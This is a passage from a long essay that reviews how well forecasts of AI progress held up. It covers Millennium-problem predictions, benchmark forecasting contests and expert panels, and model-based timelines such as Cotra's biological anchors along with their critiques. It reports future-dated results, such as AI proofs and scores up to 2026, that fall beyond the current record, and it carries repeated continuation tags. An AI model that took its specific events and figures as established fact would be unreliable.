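That panel was LEAP, a monthly survey of experts and superforecasters. The experts' median forecast gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the 60% figure as a sign that the experts expected major progress, though far less than the heads of AI companies did. If the forecast probability rose evenly between 2030 and 2040, it would have reached 50% around 2037, eleven years after the event.

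However, the question required more than a correct proof. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts it. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. So a "yes" by the end of 2027 needed a solution published by the end of 2025. Mayland gave this a 2% chance, and he will almost certainly be right.

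Even the answer for 2030 is not yet known. A proof published in 2027 could qualify in 2029 at the earliest. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026, the institute took seven years after publication to announce that the proof had met its conditions. If the institute takes that long again, a panellist who gave 20% for 2030 will score well despite having expected the proof to come much later than it did.

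Mayland suspected that the rules had lowered some panellists' answers, but also that others had interpreted the question differently. Nobody can tell how much of the median reflected views about AI without knowing which panellists had read the rules. Grace's team told the researchers in its surveys to say when a task would be feasible, so the same confusion can't explain any errors in their dates.

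A smaller forecast, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), has the same problem. Its 17 forecasters give a median date of December 2035 for AI to solve one independently and for a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The proof came about nine years before that date, but a peer-reviewed journal has yet to publish it.

### Who came closer

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later press coverage suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. If that coverage was correct, he was right about the problem. His date was off by about two months, and a rival company solved it first.

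Mayland took the remark seriously enough to put the chance at 40% by 2030, twice the median for experts or superforecasters. He said much of his work on the question was deciding whether Hassabis was a serious person. Panellists with high forecasts often cited the remark too, while those with low ones mostly didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk.

Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, who run the mathematical AI company Harmonic, also came close. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, a note on an interview with them, gives their dates as 2028 for a Millennium Prize problem and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis. These dates were two and three years too late, respectively.

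In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advances that followed, according to Todd. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Little more than a year later, AI had solved a Millennium problem and hundreds of other open problems.

All of these forecasters except Mayland had ties to AI companies, so a reader who dismissed forecasts from interested parties would have missed the best predictions. Executives' forecasts are not generally reliable, as the failed promises about self-driving cars showed. Hassabis's remark was unusual because it was about one problem his own staff were reportedly working on, so he had information that outsiders lacked.

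After September, superforecasters still gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Alpöge then released his proof. Since earlier predicted dates had also been too late, this looks like a continued failure to adjust, although a single success at 10% doesn't prove bad judgement.

### Should other dates move too?

Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Early researchers had similar expectations of chess, and Deep Blue proved them wrong. The models that prove theorems are much more general than Deep Blue, since closely related models also write software and essays. But a task can seem to require general intelligence only because people use general intelligence to do it.

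The best reason to revise the dates predicted for other fields is that forecasters could easily be making the same mistake there that they made about mathematics. Litt's point about substitution isn't specific to mathematics. If AI can do excellent research without some of the skills that researchers rely on, it might also do parts of medicine or law without all the skills of doctors and lawyers.

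A similar surprise would matter most in AI research. Williams notes that the Riemann proof seems close to the kind of mathematical work that makes AI models more capable. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that a model can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. A skill that works on many problems is more likely to carry over to AI research than one that solved a single famous problem. Similarities like these also led Dwarkesh Patel to shorten his timeline.

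However, mathematics has an advantage that few other fields share, because a computer can easily check a proof. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can verify every step. Nobody yet understands the whole argument, but the Lean and Mathlib communities needed only a day to confirm that the code proved the right statement and that several independently written checkers accepted it.

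Failed attempts matter little when answers are easy to check. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and a proof checker will pick it out. If nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, the same effort produces 10,000 candidates, and choosing one at random is no better than trying once. A company that wants to know whether a new drug is safe, or whether a merger plan will work, is much closer to the second situation. So is a publisher looking for a best-selling novel, which researchers in 2016 expected AI to produce twenty years before the theorems.

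There is reason to expect faster progress in AI research than in most office work, but slower progress than in mathematics. Researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's scores, but the scores may not reflect what they care about. Testing a method may also require training a large model, which costs far more than running a proof checker.

Litt adds that even within mathematics the models' best work covers "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but as of August 2026 that was false. Williams says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

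Besiroglu acted on this difference in 2025, when he bet that AI would soon do first-rate mathematics while also arguing that AGI was a long way off. He was right about mathematics, but that doesn't refute his view of AGI, because his reasons for expecting a long wait concerned the many other changes that a transformed economy would need.

The surveys had placed mathematics close to the end of the list, just before machines could do everything. AI managed it early, which could mean that it will manage everything else on the list early too, or that mathematics was in the wrong place. Robots still can't fold laundry at a shop worker's speed, which supports the second explanation. Someone who expected a long wait for AGI because machines couldn't do original mathematics should now choose an earlier date, but someone who expected it because AI learns unfamiliar tasks slowly has much less reason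 to change theirs.

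## How accurate were forecasts of the next one to four years?

A forecast of AI's score on a mathematics test next June can be checked that month, so a few such forecasts are enough to tell whether the forecaster knows how fast AI is improving. Someone who has expected half the actual progress three years in a row has probably misjudged the speed of progress in their longer timelines too.

Knowing how fast AI is improving isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows which score on which test would amount to AGI.

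Early forecasts showed no clear tendency to underestimate AI progress, though large underestimates came later. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI, looking from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of the results, cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

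### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest for professional forecasters on the website Hypermind. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. They spread probabilities over the possible scores, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their central guesses. He assessed the first round in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

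| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

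The forecasters had thought results as high as those on MATH and MMLU extremely unlikely. They had predicted a MATH score of just over 50% for June 2025, which surprised Steinhardt because the best system at the time scored 6.9%. AI reached the predicted score three years early.

Part of the 2022 error came from unlucky timing. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due, and the record until then had been about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Timing does not explain the error in the forecast for 2025. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter, but Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

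For the second round, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and reported the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did. The Hypermind forecasters did badly on MMLU again, and the result was far outside their range. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should give 74.2%.

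Steinhardt had listed the ways AI might improve at MATH and estimated how much each would add. He found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was about 18. Because he had written down his assumptions, he could see that he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

He also changed his mind about experts, based on two benchmarks. After the first round, he thought AI researchers had been even further off than the forecasters, but in the second round they did fairly well. He explained that the earlier opinions came from "informal hallway conversations", whereas the later ones were numerical predictions with a small reward for accuracy. This is close to comparing gut feelings with considered forecasts, though he allows that the researchers who choose to register a forecast may also be the better ones.

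Some insiders already knew the answers. One participant in the second round did not answer the MMLU question because he had learned the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before it became public.

After the first round of the forecasting contest, a reader who recalled hearing Steinhardt argue that AGI was eighty years away asked him whether he still thought so. AI had reached 50% on contest mathematics three years earlier than forecast, but that result doesn't show how much to shorten an eighty-year estimate.

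### The same people on AI and on climate technology

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. According to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament whose questions were mainly geopolitical.

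By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities that participants had given to the results AI achieved:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

They had given even lower probabilities, 2.3% and 8.6%, to Olympiad gold by July 2025. Steinhardt attributed part of the superforecasters' error to news they had missed. In their first answers they were 95% sure that the 2024 MATH score would be below 55%, apparently because they hadn't heard that Minerva had just reached 50%.

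The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they were generally optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to advance quickly.

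Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants couldn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Even so, forecasters should probably start with the current trend unless they have a strong reason to depart from it.

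The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The tournament also included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which is closer to a forecast of AGI's arrival than the risk questions are. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

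### An accurate median made from opposite errors

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people on where they thought AI would be at the end of the year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they expected faster progress than most researchers did. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
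|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast, which was almost perfect overall, combined a group that guessed too low with one that guessed too high. Among people who answered before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 24%, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result. Those who answered after the announcement expected too much further progress, and their median was around 10% above the result.

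On Cybench, some respondents based their forecasts only on how hard the tasks were, without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since skill at breaking into computers might worry regulators. This was reasonable to consider, but it didn't hold scores down.

The revenue forecast was furthest off in proportion. The survey gave a starting figure that was several months old, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the corrected starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

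Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The result fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and 57.7% for revenue. Their confidence was reasonable for most of the benchmarks but much too high for revenue.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Over a year of well-defined questions, the second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

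### Forecasts that AI overtook before they came due

The monthly LEAP panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, AI's score was 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected at least 90% by 2030.

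In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks, about five years earlier than predicted. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so the jump looks larger than it was.

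The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, AI could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

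The median expert expected the time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, and one model had just doubled the time horizon. Superforecasters have a record of expecting slower progress than experts, but they expected slightly faster progress in this survey, so that pattern may not continue.

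The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert in LEAP gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and doing years of research in days. But the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. Someone who is certain that a candidate will get 23% of the vote may still think that candidate has almost no chance of winning. The institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

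### Who came closest?

Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and later scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, though only slightly. He suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

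Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected, but AI passed that score in 2025. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon did better, and he considers it on track. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that reality moved at about 75% of the pace predicted in the scenario AI 2027, but even that scenario put the largest company's revenue far too low. Todd may have overestimated revenue, since he predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

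His ranking is useful but informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, and he judged his own work alongside other people's.

The timing of the count also favours his conclusion. If a score passes a 2030 forecast in 2026, we can already mark the forecast as too low, but we can't prove that a forecast was too high until 2030. A count taken before the deadlines will therefore exaggerate how often people underestimate scores and revenue. This bias doesn't explain away the largest misses, such as the experts' 75% on FrontierMath, but we can infer little from those misses about how many high forecasts will fail later. For AGI dates, the bias is reversed.

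Company leaders' forecasts look much worse when checked against their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk of xAI expected AI smarter than any person by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

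These failures are consistent with Todd's description, because an event that takes three times as long as predicted still misses its date. Musk made his prediction in December 2024 with a deadline one year away, so by Todd's rule the event could come as late as the end of 2027. Allowing that much extra time also makes the leaders' record harder to test. Their boldest forecasts are still open, including Amodei's that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything, and Altman's that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term.

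The Ledger's list is too small and too selective to give a failure rate. It is consistent with the larger collection in *2025 in AI predictions*, where most of the public predictions for that year also overestimated what would happen. People who make bold public claims and people who answer a panel's questions seem to err in opposite directions, so neither error should be attributed to forecasters in general.

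### Slow effects and narrow ranges

Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on the overall economy have been right so far. Todd, like most of them, had expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and he counts this among his forecasts that proved correct. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

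AI companies' revenue can far exceed a forecast without noticeably changing GDP. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in AI revenue would be about 0.3% of that, even if Americans had paid all of it. A forecaster could be badly wrong about how fast AI companies would grow and still be right that most people's jobs would continue.

A forecast of "no change yet" is also easy to get right over a short period. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. That forecast of a visible slowdown is harder to get right than a forecast that large effects won't come within eighteen months.

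Carlini (2025) asked readers of a personal website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of human participants an AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have answered 0 to 100%, which was certain to be right, but so many of their ranges don't overlap that at most half can be right, whatever the result.

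A few readers were confident that AI wouldn't beat half the participants in 2027, though Carlini thinks it probably already could when they answered. Many were sure that unemployment would be above 4%, which ruled out the possibility that it would stay the same. Carlini saw the same overconfidence in people who expect AI to take everyone's job and in people who consider it a fad, so shifting all their dates earlier wouldn't fix it.

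### Why careful forecasts came out too slow

Todd blames two technical mistakes for many of his low forecasts. The first was treating exponential growth in a score as linear. When a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4%, the gain looks small and a forecaster may expect only another two points in the next period, but the score may double again to 8%.

A score can't keep doubling, since it can't pass 100%. A common way to allow for this is to double the odds instead, meaning the number of problems AI solves for each one it fails. A score of 2% is 1 success to 49 failures. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 49, or about 4%, and doubling them again gives 4 to 49, or about 8%. If the odds double every six months, the score follows an S-shaped curve that climbs slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

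| Time since a score of 2% | Adding two points each time | Doubling the odds each time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4% | 4% |
| 1 year | 6% | 8% |
| 1½ years | 8% | 14% |
| 2½ years | 12% | 40% |
| 3½ years | 16% | 72% |
| 4½ years | 20% | 91% |

After a year, the two methods' forecasts differ by only two points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. After three and a half years, the forecasters using them disagree about whether a system will pass or fail most of the test.

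FrontierMath fits the curve fairly well. The score rose by 39 points between late 2024 and the end of 2025, from 2% to about 41%, and by another 53 points in the next nine months. The odds of a correct answer doubled about five times in the first period and about four and a half times in the second, so the pace picked up much less than the change in points might suggest. MATH scores, by contrast, stayed near 7% and then jumped to 50% with a single model. One reader of Steinhardt's post noted that scores on an older language benchmark had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release, so forecasters could have expected that scores on a new test might rise suddenly.

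Knowing about the curve can also mislead forecasters. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted a score close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The score levelled off at about 81% for the year. Forecasters have to guess where the curve will flatten, which can be below 100% if some problems are flawed or unusually hard.

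Todd's second mistake was to expect a fast trend to slow down again. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the older trend and the newer one. Suppose the time horizon used to double every eight months and now doubles every four. Over two years, the old trend multiplies it by 8 and the new one by 64. Someone who expects a doubling every six months will predict a factor of 16, a quarter of what happens if the new trend continues.

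Choosing a figure between the two trends is reasonable when there is little evidence either way, since many fast trends fade. But a forecaster who thinks the two trends are equally likely should give a range that includes both 8 and 64. The single figure of 16 leaves out that uncertainty and will be wrong whichever trend holds. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

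### When will AI forecast as well as people?

In a podcast episode, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take ten to fifteen years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*.

In July 2026, soon after Silver's ten years began, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. One AI system ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about unusual events.

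Metaculus runs a separate contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by about 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026, their lead had fallen to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The top four individual places still went to people.

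## Do timelines built on an explicit model do better?

In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues concluded that AI predictions based on models were better than those based only on an expert's intuition. Modellers have since made some large mistakes. The most influential model of the early 2020s put transformative AI around 2050, which now looks about twenty years too late, mostly because of one wrong number. The record shows that people can find the mistake in a model and recalculate, which they can't do with a bare estimate like "fifty years", but it doesn't show that models give more accurate dates for AGI than informed judgement does.

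### The evidence for simple rules

Psychologists have often compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. Armstrong and colleagues cite a review of such studies by William Grove and others (2000), and advise that experts who predict badly can often do better by designing a simple rule and using its answer. Instead of forming an overall impression, a doctor might score each patient on five symptoms and add up the points, so that two identical patients get the same prediction even if the doctor is tired.

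Researchers can test a rule like that on thousands of patients whose outcomes they already know, but there are no earlier arrivals of AGI on which to test a formula for when it will arrive. The evidence therefore applies better to things that happen repeatedly, such as the yearly fall in the price of computing, than to the date AGI arrives.

The 2014 paper also examines five famous predictions, but none allows a comparison between a model and someone's judgement on the same question. The closest is Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which extended trends in computing to describe the world of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split that description into 172 statements and had nine volunteers mark them, allowing two extra years. Of the volunteers' 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false". An investigation that Kurzweil commissioned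 had scored him at 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues sensibly concluded that his trends deserved more trust than his judgement, but his forecasts relied on both.

### Matching the speed of a brain

The oldest kind of model estimates how many operations a brain performs each second, extends the trend in computer prices, and finds the year when a machine that fast becomes affordable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the early results. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010 when he made his estimate in 1988, and 2040 when he made another in 1999. His date moved thirty years later over eleven years, a slide rate of 2.7. Around 2000, Kurzweil predicted 2029, and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, also predicted a date in the late 2020s.

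If AGI arrives by about 2030, Kurzweil and Legg will have been almost exactly right three decades in advance, but so will anyone who applied Platt's law in 2000 and said "thirty years". Moravec used the same method as Kurzweil at almost the same time and got a date eleven years later.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone differently. Growth in computing passes, because it has continued through several changes of technology and few plausible events would have stopped it. Kurzweil's broader law of accelerating change, which also covers the evolution of life, fails, because different meteor impacts could have moved its dates by millions of years. Even passing this test doesn't show that a computer as fast as a brain would be intelligent. Modern AI gets its abilities from training, which takes far more computation than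 running the finished system.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the techniques of that year. She based her answer on several comparisons to biology, weighting each by how plausible she found it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains the method.

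| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed (central figure) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network with a brain's processing power, learning from short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Network with a brain's processing power, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Network with a brain's processing power, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
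| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The length of the tasks matters because a system learns from feedback. If it takes a year rather than a second to tell whether a change to the network helped, each lesson requires millions of times more computation. Cotra considered task length the largest source of uncertainty.

She then estimated when someone could afford the training. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Combining all her estimates, she got an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median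 was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid seeming too precise.

Two years later she moved her median to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she explained that AI might transform the world once it could automate AI research, without first being able to do every kind of science. Her starting figure for computation per dollar had also been nearly ten times too low, and she admitted that she had put little thought into her forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms.

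### The number that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander traces the main error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected effective computation, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by gains in efficiency, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but measurements by Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became 200% more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, that underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and measured growth.

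A much simpler model shows how far the efficiency estimate can move a date. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 operations. Suppose AGI needs 10^35 with 2020 methods. Effective computation must then grow 10^12-fold, which takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years if it grows g-fold a year. Alexander's figures imply that Cotra expected computation to grow about 2.8-fold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, which multiply to 3.6. The middle row of this table changes only the efficiency figure, from 1.3 to 3.

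| Yearly growth in effective computation | If AGI needs 10^32 | If AGI needs 10^35 | If AGI needs 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's expectation) | 2036 | 2042 | 2052 |
| 8.3-fold (efficiency corrected) | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 |
| 10.7-fold (everything corrected) | 2029 | 2032 | 2037 |

Correcting one number brings the date forward by nine years in the middle column and by twelve in the last. The effect can be larger in Cotra's full model, because she expected spending growth and price declines to slow eventually. If both stop when AGI is still a factor of 1,000 away, closing the gap through better algorithms alone takes 26 years if they improve by 30% a year, and six years if they improve by 200%.

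Cotra based the bad figure mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers make quicker progress on a narrow test they can target directly. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that algorithms improve fastest on hard tasks, such as those at the frontier of AI.

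Other people could find the weakness because Cotra had written down where it was. She said that, of the model's main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist quoted this remark and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for some inputs where it should have used ranges.

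John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) makes a similar correction to a fuller model, published in 2023 by Tom Davidson, who also wrote the report on priors. Davidson's model adds feedback, so progress speeds up once AI can do some AI research. Crox gives the original growth rate as 2.5-fold a year and the measured one as about 12-fold, a wider gap than Alexander reports. Changing the growth rate alone moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then added an estimate of how much AI research existing systems could do, which moved the date to late 2028. After allowing for limits on money and researchers, he got an average date of 2030.

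The growth rate came from measurements, but the other change depended heavily on judgement. Crox guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and called such figures hard to ground in data. A guess of 1% would delay the date by less than half a year. The result depends much more on Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective computation. If it takes a billionfold increase, the date is delayed by almost three years. So a modeller can use data to correct some errors, but not all, years before AGI arrives.

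### Did the modeller already have a date in mind?

A timeline built on an explicit model can still reflect a gut feeling, because the modeller chooses many inputs, can see the date they produce, and may stop adjusting them when it looks reasonable. Cotra's median was thirty years away, as Platt's law would predict, and she wrote that the model's results were close to her overall view at the time. She also acknowledged that she had a reason to change too little in her later revision, since a large change would make people doubt her earlier judgement.

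A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that any bureaucracy can get a 169-page report with equations and graphs. In the commenter's view, the bureaucracy will somehow give the job to someone who sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock it.

This is hard to disprove, but the algorithm figure fits it only partly. Cotra knew of just one other study that tried to measure such progress, and it mostly predated modern AI. If she had used the 16-month halving time without slowing it down, the middle date in the first row of the table would have been 2038 instead of 2042. The correct figure would have made it 2033, so most of the error came from poor evidence. Her revision, which gave several other reasons for an earlier date, showed that she had more freedom elsewhere.

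The same pressures may affect a researcher who says "thirty years" without a model, but readers have no way to look for them there.

### Yudkowsky's case against the comparisons

Yudkowsky rejected the biological comparisons altogether. He argued that if researchers don't know how to build AGI, their estimates of what it needs have no connection to reality, and averaging several of them doesn't fix that. He also expected someone to discover a new kind of AI that would make the calculation irrelevant.

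The reply to Alexander develops the first point using the figure for evolution, which assumes that the average ancestor did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. It compares the model to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth after averaging in the return of Christ and a visit by generous aliens. The extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister should still question the rest of the forecast. Combining rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of two or so. Multiplying five such guesses with independent errors typically gives a result that is off by a factor of less than five, but a single guess that is off by a factor of a million ruins the estimate.

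Alexander answers that the date barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible comparison, a brain-like network learning from tasks that take hours to days. That shows that including worms had little effect on the date, but it doesn't show that the brain is a good guide. If all the comparisons were wrong in the same direction, removing some of them wouldn't reveal the error. In the simplified model, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of a billion moves the date by sixteen years at the growth Cotra expected and by about nine at the faster growth that was measured.

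So far, the discovery Yudkowsky expected hasn't clearly happened. Alexander thinks AI has improved largely as Cotra assumed, through more computation and better algorithms. The reply to Alexander cites test-time compute, which lets a model work for longer before it answers, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Test-time compute did speed up progress, but companies still train larger models on more data, so Alexander's reading seems closer to the truth.

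If current expectations hold, Yudkowsky was nevertheless right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did. He reasoned that either existing methods would work before the 2050s or people would have found better ones by then. This was good judgement without a calculation, which counts against the claim that explicit models always do better. But he declined to name a year, calling that "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", as quoted in a discussion of *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of the report. "Sooner than 2050" is right whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2047, so it was much easier to get right than a specific year.

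### AI 2027 and its successors

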